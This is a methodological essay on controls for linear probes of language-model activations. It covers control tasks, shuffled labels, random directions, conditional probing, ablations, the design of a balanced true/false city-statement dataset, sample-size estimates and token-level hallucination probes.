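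In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark published probes that predict the release dates of works of entertainment from Llama-2's activations. Their split puts all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set. With this split, Garg found that letter sequences in the names explained only 16 per cent of the variance in the test dates, compared with 79 per cent for the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model and 89 per cent for the one on the 70-billion model. A binary version could ask whether a work appeared before 1970 or after 2000. Leaving out the years between should make the probe more accurate.

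For places in New York City, by contrast, the names alone explained 33 per cent of the variance in location, while the probes explained 22 and 36 per cent. Borough names and numbers in the place names probably account for this.

| Feature | Wording floor | Linear probe | Independent of truth? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello disc, "mine or theirs" | 0.81 | 0.99 | yes | not in a model of ordinary text |
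| Othello disc, "black or white" | 0.80 | 0.74 | yes | suitable only as a negative control |
| Bit stated in the prompt | not measured | AUROC 1.00 | yes, if varied separately | may be a copied token |
| City–country association | 0.46 for `cities` | AUROC near 1 | yes, if half the statements are negated | the split must hold out whole cities |
| Correct translation | 0.65 | 0.97 | only with negated versions | small dataset |
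| Sentiment | AUROC 0.83 | AUROC 0.97 | yes | cue words |
| Release date | 16% of variance | 79–89% of variance | yes | needs a yes/no version |

*Scores are accuracies unless stated otherwise, and come from different models.*

Association seems the best choice for the city statements. Release dates would be a useful second control because they do not depend on knowing where cities are.

### A random label for every word

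A negative control tests for the opposite risk, that the procedure finds features that are not there. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a probe for parts of speech might learn the task itself instead of reading what the language model had computed.

Their control task keeps the texts and activations but replaces the labels. The real task has 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control, they drew one of the 45 at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary. If "dog" drew tag 12, every occurrence of "dog" had label 12, whatever the sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. No language model could have learned them beforehand, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising what each one drew. They define

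selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The probes read each word's activations at its own position in ELMo, a 2018 language model. An untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors served as a further comparison.

| Activations | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
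| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| untrained layer | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes score almost the same on the real task. The nonlinear probe memorises far more on the control task, so its 97.3 per cent on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's 71.2 per cent on the control task is also high for arbitrary labels, because common words occur many times in the test set and a probe that has memorised a word's label gets every occurrence right.

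Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained layer. But its lower control score shows that word identity is harder to exploit there, so the probe probably relies more on something that ELMo computed. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably make nonlinear probes more selective. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

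For truth probes, the equivalent control task gives each city a random yes/no label, which is the same in all four statements about that city. If the training and test sets share cities, the control score measures how well the probe can memorise cities from the activation at the full stop. If the split holds out whole cities, the control score is 50 per cent whatever the probe does, because nothing in training determines the labels of new cities. Hewitt and Liang likewise note that, in their own task, a probe can be right about words that didn't occur in training only by luck. A control task is therefore most useful when researchers suspect that a split lets probes memorise.

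### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. They also point out that a lookup table solves the control task as well as possible by returning each word's training label and guessing the most common label for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly. The task is also artificial because it gives a word like "love" the same label in every sentence, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb.

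Their alternative starts from how much uncertainty about the label remains once the activation is known. A better probe gives a closer estimate of that quantity, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. In place of random labels, they compare the activation R with a version c(R) that has lost its context, such as a fixed vector for the word. The gain from context is

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

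where T is the label and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. For English parts of speech, fixed word vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT, a language model from 2018, left 0.23. The gain of 0.16 bits is 4.4 per cent of the original uncertainty. BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, which is impossible for perfect probes and must come from fitting them on limited data.

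The argument is sound if the question is how much information an activation contains. But Pimentel and colleagues accept that, taken to its conclusion, it makes probing pointless, because the activations for a sentence normally contain exactly as much information as the sentence. They suggest studying how easily the information can be extracted. Linear accessibility is one form of this ease, and testing it requires restricting the probe to linear functions. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to selectivity as a general rule for choosing probes than to using control tasks to interpret a linear probe.

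*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) uses a trained prefix as a probe. The prefix is a list of vectors, placed before the text, that leads GPT-2 to output the right tag while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. The paper compares this probe with two ordinary probes, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

| Probe | Trained: parts of speech | Trained: control | Selectivity | Random: parts of speech | Random: control |
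|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| nonlinear | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| logistic | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of these probes. On the random network, however, it scores barely above the 12.58 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues conclude that the control score depends on both the activations and the probe. A trained network may make words easier for a probe to recognise and therefore to memorise.

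Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer had a higher control score than trained ELMo, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang's untrained layer received ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2. Both results are good reasons to report the real and control scores separately, for trained and untrained networks, instead of only the difference between the two scores.

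### A random label for every example

Many recent papers use a simpler control, which is to shuffle the labels across examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-class task on 13 models and got an average accuracy of 0.332, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 for the real labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which probes models trained on formal sequences, the control stayed within 0.2 points of 50 per cent on a yes/no task where real probes scored almost 100. In *From Encoding to Generation*, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6 per cent, where chance was 10.

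These results don't rule out a probe that detects surface features instead of truth. A probe for `has_not` would pass the same test, because shuffling the labels also breaks their connection to the word "not". *Excess Separability* therefore requires the best classifier one can build from surface differences as a second control, in addition to random labels.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a stricter shuffle. It probes for categories of tokens and shuffles the labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. The shuffled labels keep any link with those properties, so a probe that relies on those properties should do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Each test uses 20 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which occurs when the result on the real labels beats all 20.

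It also matters whether the labels are shuffled before or after the data is split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes only the training labels, so a probe should be at chance on average even if the split is faulty. A more revealing control for the city statements would randomly swap the true and false labels within each city before splitting the data. This would keep the labels balanced within each city, so the reversed patterns that push scores below 50 per cent would remain. It would also reveal statements repeated across the training and test sets, because a probe could memorise their random labels in training and score above 50 per cent.

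As a control, the same paper compresses each activation to 64 numbers with a random matrix and trains a probe on the result. This measures how much information survives compression. The 64 numbers still carry information from the activation, so the probe's score is not a chance level, though it is easy to misread as one.

### Random probe directions

One can also randomise the probe instead of the labels. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger did this for CCS, a method that searches for truth without labels, by measuring the accuracy of its random starting directions without training them. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75 per cent.

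The way researchers score CCS partly explains the 75 per cent accuracy of random directions. CCS does not determine which of a probe's two answers means "true", so researchers reverse all the answers if accuracy is below 50 per cent. If the answers are pure noise, this raises average accuracy to about 54 per cent with 100 test examples and about 51 per cent with 1,000. Reversal can't produce 75 per cent accuracy unless the random directions pick up some real signal.

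A rough calculation shows how strong the signal would have to be. Suppose that the variation within each class is Gaussian, and let r be the variance due to truth divided by all the remaining variance. In many dimensions, a random direction with the better of its two signs has an average accuracy of

½ + arctan(√r) / π.

| Share of variance due to truth | Average accuracy of a random direction |
|---|---|
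| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |

For CCS, the relevant variance is in the difference between the activations for the two opposite texts in a pair. An average accuracy of 75 per cent would mean that about half of this variance comes from which text is true. A CCS co-author replied that such results are evidence of how salient the high-accuracy directions can be, but doubted that the results hold for most models and datasets. He also objected to Roger's description of CCS as not hugely better than random, because raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent removes four-fifths of the errors.

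By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models when random directions are used to tell evaluations from ordinary conversations. The average would be 0.5 however salient the feature was, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. But the individual results from ten random draws also lay close to 0.5, which suggests that the feature accounts for little of the variance. Researchers who use this baseline should therefore report the spread of AUROCs, or choose the sign of each random direction on training data.

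### Adding the baseline to the probe

Conditional probing measures what an activation adds to the wording, even if the activation has lost some word information. One probe receives the baseline features O and another receives O together with the activation H. The gain is

accuracy(O and H) − accuracy(O).

Garg ran this on the Othello model with linear probes throughout, using the fullest move summary as O.

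| Label | O alone | H alone | O and H | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine, theirs or empty | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.180 |
| black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 | −0.001 |

The separate scores left open the possibility that the activation held useful information about black and white that the move summary lacked. The joint probe shows that a linear classifier does no better with the activation added than with the move summary alone. This result applies only to linear probes, as the nonlinear probe scored 0.89.

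A gain may also be small because only a small gain was possible. In another experiment, Garg changed the data a model received, and the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The best achievable gain had fallen by about the same proportion, so the model was still extracting a similar share of it.

For the city statements, O could be word counts. A large enough gain would show that the activation adds something to them, but that could be association rather than truth. Adding the association label to O would not settle this, because truth is the XOR of association and "not". Neither one alone helps a linear probe, and a gain could still come from a direction for their combination.

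### Changing the activations

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the feature. Palit and colleagues tried to trace what produces a probe's score. They replaced the layers of neurons in Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, a trained substitute that splits the computation into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They worked backwards from the probe's score to find the components that contributed to it, did the same for the model's next token, and then switched off different groups of these components.

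| Components switched off | Change in toxicity score | Next token changed | Change in truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only in the probe's circuit | −60% | 0% | −29% | 25% |
| only in the next token's circuit | −1% | 100% | almost none | 100% |
| in both | −64% | 38% | −93% | 67% |

Palit and colleagues removed components chosen for contributing to the probe's score, so a drop in that score was expected. More interestingly, the model's output often stayed the same. They infer that detecting a concept and producing text rely on largely separate parts of the network, though the separation is less clear for truth. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the components specific to the truth probe had almost no effect on the probe's score.

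Palit and colleagues' method can also show what a probe depends on. One of the most informative components in the truth circuit responded to the names of cities and countries. They describe it as a detector of falsehood that is sensitive to geographical mismatches. But a component that merely fired on place names could separate true from false statements in a mixture of topics where the false ones mention more places, though not in a balanced set of city statements. They acknowledge that the transcoder may merge or miss components, and they tested only two small models.

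The next token after a statement is a poor measure of whether the model uses truth, because continuing a text rarely requires judging whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark tested this more directly by measuring how intervening with a probe's direction changed the model's answers about whether statements were true. The same method could distinguish a truth direction from an association direction. Adding a truth direction should move the model towards TRUE on both plain and negated statements. Adding an association direction, at a layer before the model has taken account of "not", should move it towards TRUE on plain statements but towards FALSE on negated ones.

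Removing a direction is harder to interpret than adding one. Roger trained a CCS probe, then another at right angles to the first, and so on 20 times, and accuracy declined only slightly. In one case, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 per cent. But removing the difference between the averages of true and false texts lowered the accuracy of even supervised probes to about 50 per cent. So if truth remains readable after removing one probe's direction, that direction may have been one of many that worked.

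### Reading a failed truth probe

*Excess Separability* cites the common view that a low score, such as 55 per cent for a truth probe on a new dataset, is weak evidence that the model has no linearly accessible truth feature. That evidence can be strengthened with a positive control, here association, and a negative control, here random labels assigned before the split.

| Association | Random labels | Likely meaning of 55 per cent for truth |
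|---|---|---|
| 97% | 50% | truth is weakly accessible or inaccessible at this layer and position |
| 55% | 50% | the procedure misses even a feature that the model is known to have, so the truth score is uninformative |
| 97% | 64% | statements are probably repeated across the split, and even 55 per cent may be too high |
| 55% | 35% | the split reverses patterns between training and test, so both real scores may be too low |

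The first row calls for some caution, because a probe can succeed on a very salient control and fail on a fainter feature. Under the overfitting approximation given earlier, a corrected mean-difference probe with 5,120 weights and 8,000 training examples scores about 96 per cent on a control whose two classes are six standard deviations apart, close to the 99.9 per cent of a perfectly fitted probe. If true and false statements are only one standard deviation apart, the same probe scores 56 per cent, where a perfectly fitted one would reach 69. The probe would therefore do well on the control while missing most of the signal for truth.

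Researchers can weaken the control signal by adding random noise to its activations until a probe trained on plentiful data classifies the control feature correctly only 69 per cent of the time. If the procedure under test then scores 56 per cent on the weakened control, a score of 55 per cent on truth does not rule out a truth signal of the same strength.

Using association as the control also helps explain why a probe fails. Poulis and colleagues found association more prominent than truth in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If a probe trained on plain and negated statements finds association but not truth at such a layer, the model has probably matched the city with its country but not yet accounted for the word "not". Probing later layers would then be more useful than collecting more statements. If the probe finds release dates but neither association nor truth, the model may not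 have learned which countries these cities are in, or information about the match may not have reached the full stop.

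## Building a small probing dataset before a large one

A pilot of one or two thousand statements can expose most of these faults before a researcher builds a larger dataset. Marks went straight to 10,000 inputs, and the low score on `has_true` stayed ambiguous because the features were unsuitable, whatever the number of inputs. Each step below catches a different error:

| Step | Error it catches |
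|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and every other label that could produce the same score | a high score that supports a different claim |
| 2. Cross truth with each of those rival labels | aliasing |
| 3. Put equally many examples in every cell | partial aliasing that the overall totals hide |
| 4. Keep related statements on one side of the split | memorised pairs, and patterns that reverse between training and test |
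| 5. Train text classifiers on the same split | labels that the wording gives away |
| 6. Run a positive and a negative control | a procedure that misses real features or finds absent ones |
| 7. Fix the layer, read position and probe before testing | a lucky best score among many attempts |
| 8. Enlarge the dataset | chance variation and narrow coverage |

### Truth, negation and speaker in eight cells

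Suppose we claim that a linear probe can separate true from false statements about cities using LLaMA-2-13B's activation at the final full stop. The probe might be detecting something other than truth, such as the word "not", the speaker's name, the country's name, or the association between city and country.

Confounds outside the statement itself are easy to overlook. In one test set in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, every truthful reply came from a model with the default system prompt, and every false reply came from a model told to play a persona that denies facts. The paper's new probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on this set, but the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. Recording every label the probe might be tracking, for every example, makes it possible to score the same probe against each one. Jayabahu recorded the true value, the prescribed answer, the letter that encoded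 it and the model's actual answer.

The pilot has eight statements for each city: four different statements, each appearing once after "Alice:" and once after "Bob:". For Arequipa, the correct country is Peru and the wrong country is Colombia.

| Statement | Contains "not" | City and country belong together | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Arequipa is in Peru. | no | yes | yes |
| The city of Arequipa is in Colombia. | no | no | no |
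| The city of Arequipa is not in Peru. | yes | yes | no |
| The city of Arequipa is not in Colombia. | yes | no | yes |

The labels for truth, the presence of "not" and the speaker define the eight cells. Combining these three labels with exclusive-or gives four more, one of which is association. Any two of the seven labels agree in exactly four cells, so a probe that perfectly detects any label other than truth will be right about truth exactly half the time.

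Each combination of truth value and negation needs the same number of statements, because truth and negation can be correlated even when each is balanced overall. For example, a dataset might contain 300 plain true statements, 100 plain false ones, 100 negated true ones and 300 negated false ones. Half of the 800 statements are true and half contain "not", but labelling every statement with "not" false and every other statement true is right 75 per cent of the time.

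Countries need balancing too. If the pilot uses five cities each from Colombia and Peru, and the false statements always place Colombian cities in Peru, then "is in Peru" is true five times and false five times. This removes the small imbalance that remained in `cities`. It also helps to pair countries with similar place names, because if the wrong country were Kenya, a probe could do well by detecting that "Arequipa" doesn't look like a Kenyan name.

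The cells also help to diagnose a probe trained elsewhere, for instance on `cities` alone. Its accuracy in each kind of statement shows what it detects:

| The probe detects | Plain, true | Plain, false | Negated, true | Negated, false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| association | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| absence of "not" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
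| nothing relevant | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

The overall score cannot distinguish the last three probes.

The probe may still be tracking something other than truth. The model's own judgement agrees with truth on nearly every well-known city, so separating the two requires statements that the model gets wrong. The design also doesn't control how probable each statement is, so the researcher has to measure that and check how well it predicts the label. No choice of cities can distinguish a truth direction from a by-product of combining association with "not", but testing the probe on another kind of statement can help.

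A carefully crossed dataset can still contain a confound. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) wrote 10,720 short arguments and crossed validity with whether the rule's conclusion was negated, with 2,680 in each of the four cells. But they always had the models answer 1 for "valid" and 2 for "invalid". They searched Qwen3-8B for a few directions that were enough to preserve its answers to the arguments. When they removed the directions found at the last layer they examined, accuracy on factual questions with the answers 1 and 2 fell to zero, while accuracy on the same questions with the answers A and B was unaffected. At that layer, the directions seem to carry the digit the model is about to output. Randomising which answer letter means "valid" would separate the model's output from validity. In a middle layer, removing two directions disrupted logic but spared factual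 questions, so the answer digit does not explain all their results.

### Keeping related statements together

For the pilot, take 40 countries in 20 pairs, with five cities per country. That makes 200 cities and 1,600 statements. A pair of countries, with all its cities and their statements, goes entirely into one part of the data:

| Part | Country pairs | Cities | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
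| training | 10 | 100 | 800 |
| validation (for choosing the layer and probe) | 4 | 40 | 320 |
| test | 6 | 60 | 480 |

Every part then has perfectly balanced cells, and a statement and its negation always stay in the same part. A random split can separate them, and the resulting reversals can push scores below 50 per cent.

The test statements should also use a different template from the training statements. The researcher can write a second version of each test statement in a form that never occurs in training, such as "You would find Arequipa in Peru" and "You would not find Arequipa in Peru", each ending in a full stop. If the probe works on new countries in the old template but fails in the new one, it depends on the template. Kean and Boix-Adsera held out three of their 14 template families for this purpose, and tested separately on arguments made of invented words. *Examining Social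 Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves entire types of scenario out of training, so the probe cannot rely on recurring events.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how language models count letters. They trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, using up to 1,000 words for each count. Their split was word-disjoint, meaning that no word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and for probes on single tokens, no token did either. They considered a control task with random labels unnecessary because a probe could not succeed by memorising that "apple" contains two p's.

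In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was above 90 per cent for single tokens in the early layers and above 80 per cent at the last token of the word. It stayed below 80 per cent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The accuracy of the models' own answers was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three counts. Testing on held-out words makes the probe results much more convincing than a random split would.

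A word-disjoint split still leaves some cues. "Apple" and "apples" count as different words, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detects only word length could beat chance on words outside its training set. Matching the words for length would remove that cue.

### Shortcuts in the text

In the pilot, nearly all the words shared by the training and test statements are balanced, so a text classifier should score close to 50 per cent. A much higher score would suggest an error in building or splitting the dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a useful set of baselines for unsafe prompts, all scored on the same splits as the probe: single words, single words plus pairs of neighbouring words, runs of three to five characters,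 and character count alone.

A text classifier will not find every shortcut. Besides their own arguments, Kean and Boix-Adsera used a deduction task with invented categories. In one item, the premises are that all blints are snicks and that Hannah is a blint, and the question is whether Hannah is a snick. In an early version, every question with the answer "false" was about a category that did not appear in the premises. The rule "true if the queried word appears in the premises" therefore gave the correct answer to all 800 questions without any deduction.

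In the rebuilt task, the premises mention every queried category, so checking whether a category appears there no longer gives the answer. Some false questions now reverse a rule, while others ask about an unrelated chain of categories. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.736. The drop does not prove that the model had used the shortcut, because reversed rules are also harder to reject, but the old score was not evidence of deduction. A classifier that counts words could easily miss this shortcut, because no particular invented word has to be more common in true items. Before training any classifier, a researcher should therefore try to write one-line rules that answer the questions without using the ability under study.

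Punctuation can be a shortcut too. One of the 113 probing datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) contains texts written by humans and by ChatGPT-3.5. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as many components, few of which are active at once. One component separated the human texts from the AI texts with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. More of the AI texts ended in a full stop, and more of the human texts ended in a space.

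Their probes read the last token, where this cue was easiest to detect. An ordinary logistic probe run over 2.8 million tokens of general text was also most active on punctuation. Ending every text with the same character would remove the cue at the last token, though attention could still carry information about earlier punctuation to it.

Length and negation affect datasets used specifically to measure truthfulness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic classifier on six surface features of an answer, including its word count and number of negations, without giving it the question.

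| Benchmark | AUROC from six surface features | Main cue |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | false answers average 11.2 words, correct ones 2.3 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 | length and other features (length alone gives 0.710) |
| TruthfulQA, two-answer version | 0.715 | negation |

On TruthfulQA, the classifier was right 68.9 per cent of the time, although both answers to a question were always on the same side of the split. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. The negation cue comes partly from the subject, because the questions concern popular misconceptions and a correct answer often has to deny something.

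Namjoo and colleagues repaired the dataset by removing the pairs that most strengthened the surface pattern, refitting the classifier after each removal. They then put back any pairs that did not raise the AUROC above their limit. Of 790 pairs, 476 remained, with an AUROC of 0.528. The procedure uses that AUROC to decide when to stop, so the low value is only weak evidence about cues outside the six features. Removing examples can also change how difficult a dataset is.

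A milder remedy is to compare only examples of similar length. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) does this by dividing replies into 20 length bands and sampling within them.

### Controls and fixed choices

The pilot can use association as the positive control and random city labels as the negative control. If whole cities are held out for testing, a probe trained on the random labels should score about 50 per cent, and a much higher score would point to a leak between the training and test sets.

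The researcher then uses the validation countries to choose the layer, read position and type of probe before scoring anything on the test countries. Forty layers, three positions and two types of probe make 240 combinations. If none of them contained information about truth, and their scores on 480 independent test items were independent of one another, the best would still score about 56 per cent by luck. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real effect is smaller, but it could easily be mistaken for a weak truth signal. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) identifies this freedom to choose among analyses as a danger in its own design.

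Kantamneni and colleagues tried five kinds of probe with ten settings each and used validation data to choose the best one before measuring it on the test set. The steps that prepare the activations should also be fitted on the training data alone, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does when it rescales the activations and reduces their dimensions.

### How many statements the test needs

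Write p for the accuracy that the test should be able to tell from 50 per cent. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level that succeeds 80 per cent of the time (its power), the number of independent test items is about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

Statements about the same city are not independent. If the model has not learned where Arequipa is, the probe will perform at chance on all eight statements about it. With m statements per city and a correlation of ρ between the probe's successes on any two of them, the required number of statements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For eight statements per city and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.4.

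| Accuracy to tell from 50% | Independent items | Statements, eight per city | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 110 | 14 |
| 60% | 194 | 470 | 59 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,880 | 235 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 11,800 | 1,470 |

The pilot's 60 test cities are therefore enough to detect an accuracy of 60 per cent, but not one of 55 per cent. If ρ were 1, each city would count as a single item, and detecting 55 per cent would take 780 cities.

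The pilot also gives a better estimate of ρ. Cities in the same country may share errors too, so the safest way to measure uncertainty is to resample whole country pairs. Six pairs give only a rough estimate of that uncertainty. Rotating the test set so that it includes each pair in turn uses all 20, but the resulting probes share much of their training data.

When a text classifier scores above 50 per cent from wording alone, the probe has to beat that classifier. The number of test items required depends on how often exactly one of the two is right. Detecting a lead of five percentage points takes about 310 independent items if exactly one is right on 10 per cent of them, and about 940 if exactly one is right on 30 per cent.

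### What a larger dataset improves

More test statements make the score more precise, and more training statements reduce overfitting. Because the pilot's cells are balanced, a mean-difference probe can work without a correction for "not" or the speaker. Assume that truth separates the classes by two standard deviations, that the noise is equal in all 5,120 directions, and that the statements are independent. The expected accuracy is then:

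| Training statements | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 800 | 64% |
| 8,000 | 78% |
| 80,000 | 83% |
| no limit | 84% |

Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the loss at 800 is probably smaller. Training on smaller subsets would show whether more data is likely to help.

Adding statements can also widen a dataset's coverage, but only if they differ from the existing ones. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets tested detection of the phrase "living room". A single component had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. More English sentences would not have revealed this. The city design also has a practical limit, because detecting an accuracy of 55 per cent takes 24 country pairs for testing alone and not every country has five well-known cities, so other topics are a better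 source of new statements.

Adding more statements of the same kind doesn't remove aliasing or a shortcut. The rule that gave the correct answer to all 800 questions would also have worked on all 8,000 in a larger set built the same way.

Collecting more data doesn't correct wrong labels either. Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people had marked as grammatical or not. They noticed that when a probe's output differed from the label, the label usually looked mistaken, so they had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. The majority vote contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. The language models also make mistakes, and an earlier check with native speakers had found disagreement on only 13 per cent. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, a perfect probe would score 75 per cent, and a larger test set would only measure that score more precisely.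 More training data partly averages out random label errors, but if the errors are consistent, the probe learns the wrong rule.

### Labelling individual tokens

A single score for a whole answer does not show where the answer goes wrong. An informal experiment, *Try training token-level probes*, labelled each token instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. For example, "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is" ends in "Paris" in one answer and "London" in the other. A smaller Claude model then marked the tokens that made the wrong answer false. It omitted tokens from about 10 per cent of the answers and marked none in about 30 per cent, so only about 100 examples were usable.

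The researcher trained a logistic probe on activations after layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, labelling wrong words 1 and all other tokens 0, including every token of the correct answers. On most held-out examples, the probe responded to the wrong word and little else, but it failed on Warsaw and Sofia. Probes trained on the average activation or on the last token gave more diffuse scores. A probe trained with every token of a false answer labelled 1 did badly, as expected, because the true and false answers begin with the same tokens.

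The token-level probe also classified whole answers better than the probe trained on averages, although it had only 114 labelled statements and the other had more than 600. The two had different test sets, so luck may have contributed. The researcher used the test set to choose the penalty on large weights and was slightly selective about which examples to show. The probe did not immediately work well on statements in another format. Claude wrote the answers, so the experiment doesn't measure whether Qwen intends to deceive.

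Per-token labels introduce their own confounds, the most obvious of which is token position. Suppose that both answers in a pair have 12 tokens and differ only in the last, which is "London" in one and "Paris" in the other. Only one of the 24 tokens is wrong, so a probe that never flags a token is 96 per cent accurate. A probe that flags the last token of every answer has an AUROC of 0.98, because it ranks the wrong token above 22 of the 23 others and level with one. If we compared only the last tokens, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it cannot tell "London" from "Paris".

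The researcher suggested shifting all the labels by one token as a check, but did not run it. Shifting them one token earlier would be especially useful because the two answers are identical up to and including that token, so any success must come from position or grammar. *Refit the Probe* similarly accounts for position in formal sequences by comparing its control probes with predictions from position alone.

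Position is also a problem in practice. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines detectors for objects that a model mentions in a caption but that are not in the image. Using only how late the object appears in the caption worked about as well as methods based on the model's internal signals. The scores of several of those methods also correlated strongly with position, which suggests, but does not prove, that they use position as a shortcut.

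A probe may also detect improbable words instead of false statements, since "London" is an unlikely word after "the capital of France is". Statements such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would help to separate the two, because a small model may assign the wrong word a higher probability than the right one. Sometimes the probe also reads a word before the statement is complete enough to judge. In "The human heart has three chambers", a probe applied at "three" lacks the word "chambers", which shows what the number refers to.

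Larger projects try to detect invented names, dates and other entities in long replies. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels every token of an unsupported entity 1 and all other tokens 0. At test time, an entity's score is its highest token score. Scoring entities instead of tokens means a probe gets no credit for giving ordinary words low scores. But taking the maximum tends to give longer names higher scores. If each token of a genuine name had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a four-token name would have a 19 per cent chance. The labels also count "insufficient information" as hallucination, so a probe might partly detect obscure entities instead of invented ones.

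*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses separate probes to predict whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity and whether that entity is hallucinated. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and reports precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that are flagged). A probe that never flags a token has a recall of zero, and the last-word rule in the example above has a precision of only 50 per cent.

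Some of these detectors are not linear. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a neural network outperforms linear probes on this task and attributes the difference to nonlinear patterns in the activations. A more flexible probe can also make better use of position and word identity, so it needs the same controls.

### What to do after the pilot

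| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A text classifier or one-line rule scores well above 50% | the wording gives away the label | find the cue and rewrite the statements before probing |
| Random city labels score well above 50% | related statements are on both sides of the split | repair the split and discard the earlier scores |
| Association scores near 50% | the procedure is faulty, or the model does not know these cities | ask the model where the cities are, then check the code, layer and position |
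| Truth scores high on plain statements and low on negated ones | the probe detects association | train on all eight cells and try later layers |
| Truth scores high in the old template and near 50% in the new one | the probe depends on the template | add templates before adding cities |
| Truth scores 55–60%, and accuracy rises with more training data | there may be a weak signal and too little data | add countries and topics, then test on new ones |
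| Truth scores near 50% in every cell and no longer improves, while a weakened control succeeds | truth is probably not linearly accessible at this layer and position | report the negative result for that layer and position |
| Truth scores high in every cell and in both templates | the probe detects truth or a rival outside the design | scale up, adding other topics and statements that the model gets wrong |
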